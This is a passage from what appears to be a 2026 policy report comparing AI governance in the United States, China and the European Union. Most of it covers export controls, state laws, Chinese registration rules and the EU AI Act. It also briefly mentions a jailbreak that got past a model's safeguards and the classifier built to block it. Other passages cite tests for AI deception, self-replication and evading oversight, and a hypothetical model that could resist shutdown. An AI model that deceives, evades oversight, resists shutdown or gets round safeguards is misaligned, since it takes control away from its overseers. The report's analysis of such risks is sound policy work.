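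Anthropic's tests cast doubt on this reason for withdrawing the model. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive removed a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the Commerce Department published no evidence against it. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

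Officials had some grounds for caution, since the model had been public for three days and a narrow bypass can be an early sign of a broader one. Those grounds would justify an urgent investigation, but they less clearly justified a ban by nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

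The controls ended in stages. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, the government let a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos again. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

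Anthropic had also made promises. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) describes a letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company would "proactively deter and address security risks" and work with the government on standards for later models. Anthropic's own list of promises includes early access for government testers, quick warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official research. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any requirement for preclearance.

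The episode also affected OpenAI, which at the government's request first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI did not think this should become "the long-term default". The request was not a legal order, but a rival's newest models were offline at the time, and a company in that position would probably hesitate to refuse.

### Was the suspension lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* later analysed it. Lawfare explains that the requirement applies at once, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs.

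Such a letter works only if there is an export. Sending a model's weights to Paris would be an export, and so would giving controlled technology to a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, which the regulations treat as a "deemed export" to France. But someone who uses Fable only sends questions and gets answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

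The government's best answer is probably that access to a model's replies gives away part of the technology, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of it. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. With effort, an engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

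The department's citations add to the doubt. It cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China, although the letter applied equally to Canadians and Danes. It also cited a statute that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Lawfare, however, called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A suit filed on 23 June challenged the letter, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

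Adding the models to the official list of controlled items might have been more straightforward. But the category for model weights would have come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which this administration had repealed as a burden on innovation. The repeal left the administration with a weaker legal basis when it wanted to act.

The suspension also undercut the export policy of July 2025, under which the US government asked other countries to rely on American AI. Foreign customers now knew they could lose access to a model on a Friday evening because of a letter they were not allowed to read. This gave any government that understands "controllable" as independence from foreign suppliers a strong reason to want a second supplier.

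### The unpublished framework

White House officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected companies three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Axios obtained an outline from people who had attended briefings (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer does not release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. While the government reviews a model, the developer is to keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, so the government will learn little from the review about systems early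 in training.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. This leaves an awkward gap, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did. The exemption also covers the strongest Chinese open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for these models, since it depends on companies that want good relations with Washington. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open models.

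CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the text as of 10 September. There is a reasonable case for keeping the cyber tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers and would let developers train for them, but that case does not apply to the definitions or the timetable. A company outside the briefings cannot comply with a procedure it has not seen, and neither Congress nor the public can check whether officials follow it.

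### State laws and the attempt to override them

While federal officials relied on requests and letters, two large states passed laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same general threshold as the order Trump had revoked. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law.

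| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Closely follows California |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models before release | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
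| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Neither statute gives the state the power to approve models. Large developers must write down how they handle catastrophic risk and can be fined if they depart from what they wrote. The penalties are small for companies of this size (Anthropic's last funding round valued it at $965 billion), so the laws probably work more through publicity and the threat of litigation.

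Trump tried to remove such laws with *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an order he signed on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state statute, so he set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked for a bill that Congress could pass to override state rules, with exceptions such as child safety. Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department later joined a suit by xAI, but the suit targeted Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft, published around the time of the June order, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The June order does nothing about state laws.

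The case for one federal rule is strong in principle. A developer offers the same model in all 50 states, so the strictest state can set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with different definitions and deadlines costs money, which a large company can spare more easily than a small one. The federal government also has better intelligence about foreign attackers than any state attorney general. Carvão and colleagues add that legislators in Congress and the states have introduced hundreds of AI bills, and that badly designed rules can entrench the companies already in the market.

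Defenders of state laws can answer that a bill is not a law, and that the two big frontier statutes have grown more alike. California lets its officials accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's own. States can also try different approaches while nobody knows which will work. Concentrating authority in one place is a further worry. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that regulated companies tend to capture their regulators, and a few calls from executives reportedly helped delay the June order and may have helped shorten its review period.

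Whether overriding the state laws is a good idea depends largely on what would replace them. A federal statute with published duties that apply equally to all frontier developers would be better than two or more state versions, and Anthropic asked for rules of that kind after the suspension. Overriding the states in favour of the August framework would replace a legal duty with a voluntary arrangement. The value of the temporary override in the bipartisan draft depends on the duties that come with it.

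By the end of August 2026, the federal government had reached level 2 on the five-step scale by securing voluntary pledges from developers. The framework outlines part of a procedure but falls short of level 3 because it is unpublished and does not require any specific action after a bad result. The government enforced a legal requirement against a single company for 18 days in June. This resembled level 5 but did not meet it, because there was no general duty before or after the letter. California's law is at level 4 because it is a legal duty in force, and New York's will reach that level when it takes effect in January 2027.

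## China up to July 2026: state control and rapid adoption

Chinese companies have had to clear public chatbots with the authorities since August 2023, almost three years before Trump offered American developers a voluntary review. The Chinese government also wants AI agents and smart devices in use almost everywhere by 2030. Its leaders use the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) for both policies. The phrase goes back at least to a 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body.

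### The phrase from 2023 to 2026

On 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) proposed international rules for AI in the *Global AI Governance Initiative*. The ministry called for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". It wanted developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social order", as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry was addressing other governments, but an official of the Cyberspace Administration soon proposed the initiative as a guide for standards at home, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

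Xi Jinping used "controllable" in two senses at a Politburo study session in April 2025. According to the official account, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called for an "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists, explains that "autonomously" here means free of troublesome foreign dependence. Even a perfectly reliable American chip doesn't meet this standard, because Washington can stop further shipments. Later in the session, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI". A model trained in Hangzhou on Chinese chips can be controllable in the first sense but not the second, for example if it deceives its users.

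Specialists disagreed about the significance of Xi's remarks on risk. Scott Singer called them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, noted that Chinese leaders had never before described the risks as "unprecedented", but also that Xi named no technology or scenario. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed. The official account doesn't mention large language models or general-purpose AI.

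In July 2025 the government presented its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan uses the formula "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", much like the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), but omits the 2023 demand that AI always remain under human control. The ninth of its 13 points asks public bodies to become "leaders and pacesetters" in applying AI, and the tenth covers the governance of AI safety.

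It returned on 17 July 2026, when Xi himself spoke at the opening of the next conference. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He also said that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

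The official English version changes the emphasis in places. It translates 安全、可靠、可控 as "safe, secure and controllable", which omits "reliable" and renders *anquan* (安全) as both "safe" and "secure". In Chinese, Xi says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The English version replaces this with "great emphasis on safety and security", so people who read only the English don't learn that China gives development equal weight.

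### Four meanings of "controllable"

Officials use the same characters for all the meanings of the phrase, so word counts like those of Guo and Zhang cannot distinguish between them. A reader can usually tell which meaning is intended from the surrounding sentences.

More Chinese law deals with control of content than with any other meaning of "controllable" AI. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview by the Stockholm institute ISDP, the French analyst Tom Abram says the authorities' first concerns are social stability and the Party's control over information, ahead of individual rights. In this sense, a controllable chatbot does not give answers the Party would censor if a person published them.

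Technical reliability is the meaning closest to what an engineer would expect. The 2023 initiative asked for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and Xi in 2026 called for a "trusted tool". Officials often mix this with protection against misuse. In etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, promised to keep AI "safe and controllable" and under human control. The risks Wang listed were data abuse, deepfakes and leaks of private information, none of which involves a machine escaping human control.

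Xi used "autonomously controllable" to mean independent of foreign suppliers. Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system, at the July 2026 conference where Xi spoke. Fortune (2026) presents the system as part of China's drive for self-reliance.

Chinese officials have also addressed loss of control in the sense that worries many AI researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, collects the main statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The most specific statement came in November 2024, when Xi and Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

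Xi's sentence on "overstretching" national security is about independence, although it directly follows his sentence on human control. He named no country, but the United States justifies its chip controls on grounds of national security, and five weeks earlier it had used the same grounds to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Read together, the two sentences suggest that each state should have its own laws, monitoring and emergency plans, and that no state should restrict what others may buy. Someone who sincerely fears loss of control can hold this view, since denying China chips does not make an American model safer. But the objection to restrictions would also apply to an international safety agreement that limited the supply of chips.

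### AI Plus

The main policy on the pace of adoption is "AI Plus". In *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, China's State Council (2025) set a target of over 70 per cent for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The Council wants AI in laboratories, farm machinery, classrooms, clinics and government offices, as well as more Chinese chips, more data and more open-source models.

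The Council did not say what the percentages measure, so the target will be easy to declare met. The figures published since then do not clarify this much. Wang's commission put AI use in key industries above 80 per cent in July 2026. Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026) cites an industry ministry figure of just over 30 per cent for large and medium-sized companies. Global Times' *China’s generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that more than 700 million people in China, over half the relevant population, used generative AI by mid-2026. All three figures may be correct, since they cover different groups.

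The push continued in March 2026, when the government's annual work report promised faster use of AI agents. Technology companies were already spending tens of billions of yuan on subsidies for AI services. People's Daily's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026) describes customers in Hangzhou queuing for cheap drinks they had ordered by talking to a chatbot.

### Why Beijing sees no conflict between control and speed

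China can combine state control with rapid deployment largely because its targets are about adoption. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing for DigiChina, argues that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States by spreading AI through the economy, without racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If she is right, the government can put models it has already checked into hospitals and factories.

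The checks also apply mainly when a company offers a service to the public. They do little to restrict training a model or using it inside a company. Once a model has passed, other businesses can build on it with a lighter form of registration.

Adoption can even increase control, at least over information. The State Council wants AI to help officials identify online content precisely and deal with risks in real time. In CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), on a Politburo session about the internet, the translators conclude that Xi sees AI more as an aid to the Party's control of the Chinese internet than as a threat to it. Adoption can also make China less dependent on foreign suppliers, because every factory that buys Chinese chips helps to pay for a supply that Washington cannot cut off.

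In 2023 Zhang Jun warned of AI becoming a "runaway wild horse". Xi, giving the official view in his 2026 speech, called it a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability". In the Chinese text of his closing passage, which is more explicit than the English, he says that the faster the technology advances, the more exactly officials must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must complete their measures against loss of control. He presents speed there as a reason to improve control and does not mention slowing down.

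This is coherent for content and chips but works less well for loss of control. Testing a new kind of system takes time, and if capabilities advance faster than the tests, even diligent testing would require a delay that nobody is willing to accept. AI agents make this harder because nobody approves each of their steps, and the State Council's 90 per cent target covers agents as well as phones and watches.

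Some Chinese officials may see this. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, also writing in DigiChina's collection, expects Beijing to support AGI as long as it has economic uses and basic safety mechanisms, and to look for new ways to govern it. She rejects the common assumption that the Party would forbid AGI for fear of being unable to control it.

### From training to launch

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou is building a chatbot with a "companion" mode that acts as a friend. The start-up needs no permission to train the model. The 2023 rules on generative AI services exempt research and internal use, so its engineers could work with the model internally for a year without the public-facing rules applying.

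Before launching a chatbot, a company must carry out a security assessment. The rules require this of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any general chatbot. The company tests the model against the standard on basic safety requirements, which lists 31 risks in five groups. The groups are violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine. Under the February 2024 version, the company must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. It also needs one set of questions that the model must refuse and another that it must not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's history and political system, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding every question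 about China.

The start-up then files the model with the Cyberspace Administration, which can test it too. Officials call this filing, but a company cannot launch without it and will probably think of it as a licence. ISDP's interviewee calls it "licensing". According to Abram, the registration system helps the state map, monitor and keep control of a very large industry.

Since September 2025, China has required most AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The labels help people recognise deepfakes and help the authorities trace them, but a correctly labelled video can still be fraudulent.

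The companion mode falls under newer rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, two days before Xi's speech. Abram links the rules to public concern about products such as Xingye, a companion app from the developer MiniMax. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children, and have a person take over if a user talked of suicide. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (South China Morning Post, July 2026) reports that two of the largest companies were withdrawing features. Four months before the draft, the State Council had encouraged developers to make more "companionship" applications. The government promoted a product and then restrained it once people complained, roughly the pattern Abram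 describes in Chinese regulation generally.

After launch, the start-up must stop illegal output, correct the model and report the problem. The Cyberspace Administration enforces these rules, and reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign.

| Duty | Main concern | Dangerous capabilities or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | Political content, discrimination, rights, accuracy | General advice to watch for deception, self-copying, malware and weapons; no required test |
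| Filing | The same, plus the state's knowledge of who offers what | The regulator could refuse a dangerous model, but no published threshold tells it when |
| Labelling | Origin of images, text, sound and video | None |
| Rules on human-like services | Emotional dependence, children, harmful content | None directly |

China has less to add than the table may suggest, because it already has a regulator that can keep a service off the market, which the American federal government largely lacks. If the Cyberspace Administration added a test of whether a model helps people make a pathogen, the test would apply to every company that wants to launch a public chatbot, but not to models that companies keep internal.

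### AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The fullest Chinese treatment of loss of control is in Framework 2.0, a non-binding document. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. They found that concern had grown about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, and that concern about political content had not fallen.

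Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework adds the prevention of loss of control to its governing principles. It also makes technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, from design to use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. These give well-intentioned developers a starting point, but the framework sets no penalty for ignoring them.

According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework takes this form because the Cyberspace Administration was in no hurry to make more binding law after its rules on generative AI, and annual updates let it keep its influence without doing so. The rules on human-like services have since added binding duties, but these cover dependence and content. The comprehensive AI law that the State Council announced in 2023 had still not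 been passed in July 2026, when Wang promised to speed up legislation.

Like the framework, the standard on basic safety requirements is not a statute, but a company has to meet it to get through filing. TC260 could later turn parts of the framework into a similar standard, which would be a better sign of official concern than another version of the framework.

### What Chinese developers promise and publish

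Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed the Chinese safety pledge of December 2024, which a state-backed industry alliance organised. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. The pledge is level 2 on the five-step scale. The companies did not agree on any capability that would make them hold back a model, so the pledge contains no if-then commitment to check them against. Zhipu had gone further in May 2024, when it joined international developers at the Seoul summit in promising to publish such thresholds before the next summit, in Paris, but it missed that deadline.

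Most of these companies release the weights of many or all of their strongest models. According to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

The companies have good commercial reasons for this. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy protects a technical lead only briefly, and that publishing attracts talented people. Alibaba can give away its Qwen models and charge customers for the cloud computing to run them. Companies short of advanced chips also benefit when other people run the models on their own machines.

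*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, presents open models as international public goods that free poorer countries from dependence on a few firms. Its examples include Malaysia, where a company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips and a national laboratory has adapted Zhipu's. The American suspension of Fable 5 makes this argument hard to dismiss, although Malaysia would still depend on China for its next chips and model.

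The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3 if researchers found that it could plan a serious cyberattack. Users can also retrain downloaded weights to remove the safeguards, and a Chinese filing does not bind users abroad. Chinese policy has not settled how to handle these risks. The State Council rewards open-source work and wants universities to count it towards students' credits, while TC260 lists the abuse of open models among the growing risks. In the 2025 action plan, the government asked for "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities, which would be a first step.

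Testing is especially important before an open release, because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. There is little public evidence of such tests. DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of its R1 model with its article in *Nature* in 2025, but it mostly measured harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks. It did not show whether the model would evade oversight or how much it could help someone build a weapon. The best Chinese work on those questions has come from outside the companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tested a range of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) for risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, self-replication and deception. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", although several had reached the lower "yellow" level, most often for persuasion.

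Developers may run similar tests and keep the results private or share them with officials. Outsiders, such as a hospital in Kuala Lumpur deciding whether to install the model, cannot tell whether they do.

### How much do the statements prove?

MIRI takes an optimistic view. Its July 2026 memo quotes Xi on human control and loss of control. It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" was an obvious danger that people were ignoring, as well as scientists with official positions. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, has said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. His colleague Yi Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

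The memo makes a fair case that fear of losing control of AI is well established in Beijing as well as in the West. Chinese officials have raised it since at least 2023, and Xi himself was doing so by 2026. But MIRI didn't compare the statements it collected with China's conduct, and it stopped quoting Xi just before his sentence on national security. The omission matters a lot for MIRI's aims. An agreement to halt the development of superintelligence would probably have to track and restrict advanced chips, and Xi was asking other countries to reject the kind of national-security arguments Washington uses to justify restricting them. The scientists' statements are weaker evidence of official policy than the politicians' statements. Geopolitechs thinks much of the academic debate has had little influence on what the government does.

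Sceptics can point to what China gains from this language. In the same speech, Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, joint centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. On the same day, Chinese ministries issued a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source models, summarised in the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A separate ethics plan, described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), calls for cooperation on managing risks.

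Much of this would be useful to a country with few engineers and data centres. It would also create customers for Chinese technology and supporters for Chinese standards. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South and did not mention any power to inspect or stop a model. WAICO is also hard to reconcile with China's insistence that the United Nations should be the main forum. Yao et al. report that the BRICS countries, including China, rejected duplication in AI governance, which a new organisation in Shanghai seems to create.

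Abram, whom ISDP interviewed, gives a more balanced account. He thinks China wants a reputation as a responsible power and international norms compatible with the Party's security. He also thinks Chinese participants in discussions of AI ethics are sincere, and that Europe should work with them on technical safety. The Party has good reason to fear losing control of AI, as it already does with chat forums, and this fear can be real even though it is self-interested.

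The statements are therefore decent evidence that Beijing understands the problem and will talk about it, but poor evidence that it will make sacrifices to address it. A filing requirement to test for dangerous capabilities would be stronger evidence, because it would slow Chinese companies down. So would a decision to keep a powerful model's weights private on safety grounds. Neither was public policy by July 2026, and in the autumn Beijing rejected a slowdown even as it agreed to a dialogue with Washington.

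### Commitment levels in July 2026

| Meaning of "controllable" | Strongest commitment | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Control of content | Assessment, filing and labelling rules, with action against products that break them | 5 |
| Technical reliability | Legal duty to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content; detailed recommendations in Framework 2.0 | 4 |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Politburo and State Council policy on chips and software | 1 |
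| Prevention of loss of control | Official speeches and Framework 2.0; the companies' pledge of December 2024 | 1 for the state, 2 for companies |

The reliability rating is generous. The law requires answers to be made more accurate, but this duty is so vague that a regulator could rarely prove a breach except through the content tests.

The scale gives a misleadingly low result for independence, because the state is setting a goal for itself and can pursue it with money and instructions. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. This instruction probably affects more decisions than many published laws do.

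Xi has now spoken publicly about loss of control over AI, and TC260 has written technical advice on it, but no published rule would require a Chinese company to stop if it trained a model that could resist shutdown.

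## The European Union, 2024 to 2026: certified products and postponed duties

European law comes closer than Chinese law to making a developer stop. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a company to withdraw a dangerous AI model from the European market, but by December it had not done so. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which make up most of the law, will not start until the end of 2027.

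### How trust became a matter of product law

In 2019 a group of experts chosen by the Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", with seven requirements beginning with human agency and oversight. When the Commission proposed a law two years later, it needed rules that inspectors could check, so it borrowed the method the EU already used for toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and the manufacturer declares that its product complies and puts the CE mark on it. The method also suited the EU's legal powers, which are broad for anything sold across its internal borders. This borrowing from product law explains why conformity assessment is so central in the European texts that Guo and Zhang analysed.

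According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places heavy duties on the uses it lists as high-risk. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think-tank report that Amazon and Microsoft supported, describes the result as "assertive State control via regulation". That description fits the rules for the largest models fairly well, but it fits ordinary high-risk products less well, because the state writes the requirements and leaves most of the checking to the seller.

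### A hiring tool on its way to market

Suppose a company in Lyon has written a program that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. The Act lists employment as a high-risk area but exempts tools that perform only a narrow task. A program that converts CVs into a single format would probably be exempt. The Lyon program is not, because ranking candidates involves profiling them, and the Act allows no exception for profiling.

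The company must then manage the risks for as long as the product is in use. It must identify foreseeable harms, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the program may learn from past hiring decisions to mark down anyone with a career gap, which would disadvantage mothers most. The company must check its training data for such bias, write technical documentation and make the program keep logs. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, also lists quality management, accuracy and human oversight among the duties.

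Article 14, on human oversight, is the Act's main account of what it means to control an AI system. The company must design the program so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust a machine's answer (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
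- stop it, with a button or something similar.

The employer who buys the program must give this job to someone with the necessary training and authority, so a member of the employer's staff controls the program. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation in some cases but cannot stop the program.

This standard is demanding, but a heavy workload could easily keep it from working. A recruiter with 800 applications and one free afternoon will read only the top 20, so although she can override the program's rankings, she won't see a good candidate it ranked 640th.

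A company that makes a hiring tool must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. An independent notified body takes part in the assessment of some products, such as many medical devices, but the company assesses a hiring tool itself. It checks its quality system and documents against the AI Act, signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then sell the tool in all 27 member states without waiting for an official's approval. If it has followed the official European standards, the authorities presume that it complies. After the sale, it must monitor the tool, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it changes the tool substantially.

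The procedure has little to do with the speed of deployment. A company that meets the requirements in a month may sell its product then, and it may offer a far more capable version a month later if that version also passes.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act can classify a hiring tool by its purpose, but the model underneath may have many other uses, so the Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting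 AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among these risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

A developer whose training run crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and can keep training in the meantime. None of these rules involves a CE mark or a permit.

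Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants helped develop it, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it adopt a safety framework much like those several developers already had, have outsiders test their models, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

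The safety chapter also commits signatories to proceed with development or release only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest any EU text comes to limiting the pace of development, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Meta and Google criticized the draft in February 2025. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan calling the draft's requirements "unworkable and technically infeasible". Google still signed the final version, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no major Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still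 obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ ζητά κοινή γραμμή με τις ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on the June 2026 G7 summit, says Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders and technology executives that aircraft are tested before they fly. She wanted independent bodies to evaluate AI models before they reach the market. That would be stricter than the current EU system, which doesn't require a general-purpose model to have a certificate from a public authority before release, as an airliner must before it carries passengers. Her comparison doesn't cover the pace of development, since aviation regulators don't limit how quickly engineers may design a better aircraft.

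### From competitiveness to the Digital Omnibus

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's economy that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe had largely missed the gains from the internet and that heavy regulation was holding back its young technology companies. If AI is the next chance to catch up, rules that delay its use do harm that a regulator might overlook. A year later Draghi called for a pause in the rules for high-risk AI systems until their drawbacks were better understood.

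At the Paris summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said she wanted AI to be everywhere and announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ θα κινητοποιήσει 200 δισ. ευρώ για επενδύσεις στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2025). That month the Commission also withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. GZERO Media reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied giving in to American pressure and said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment.

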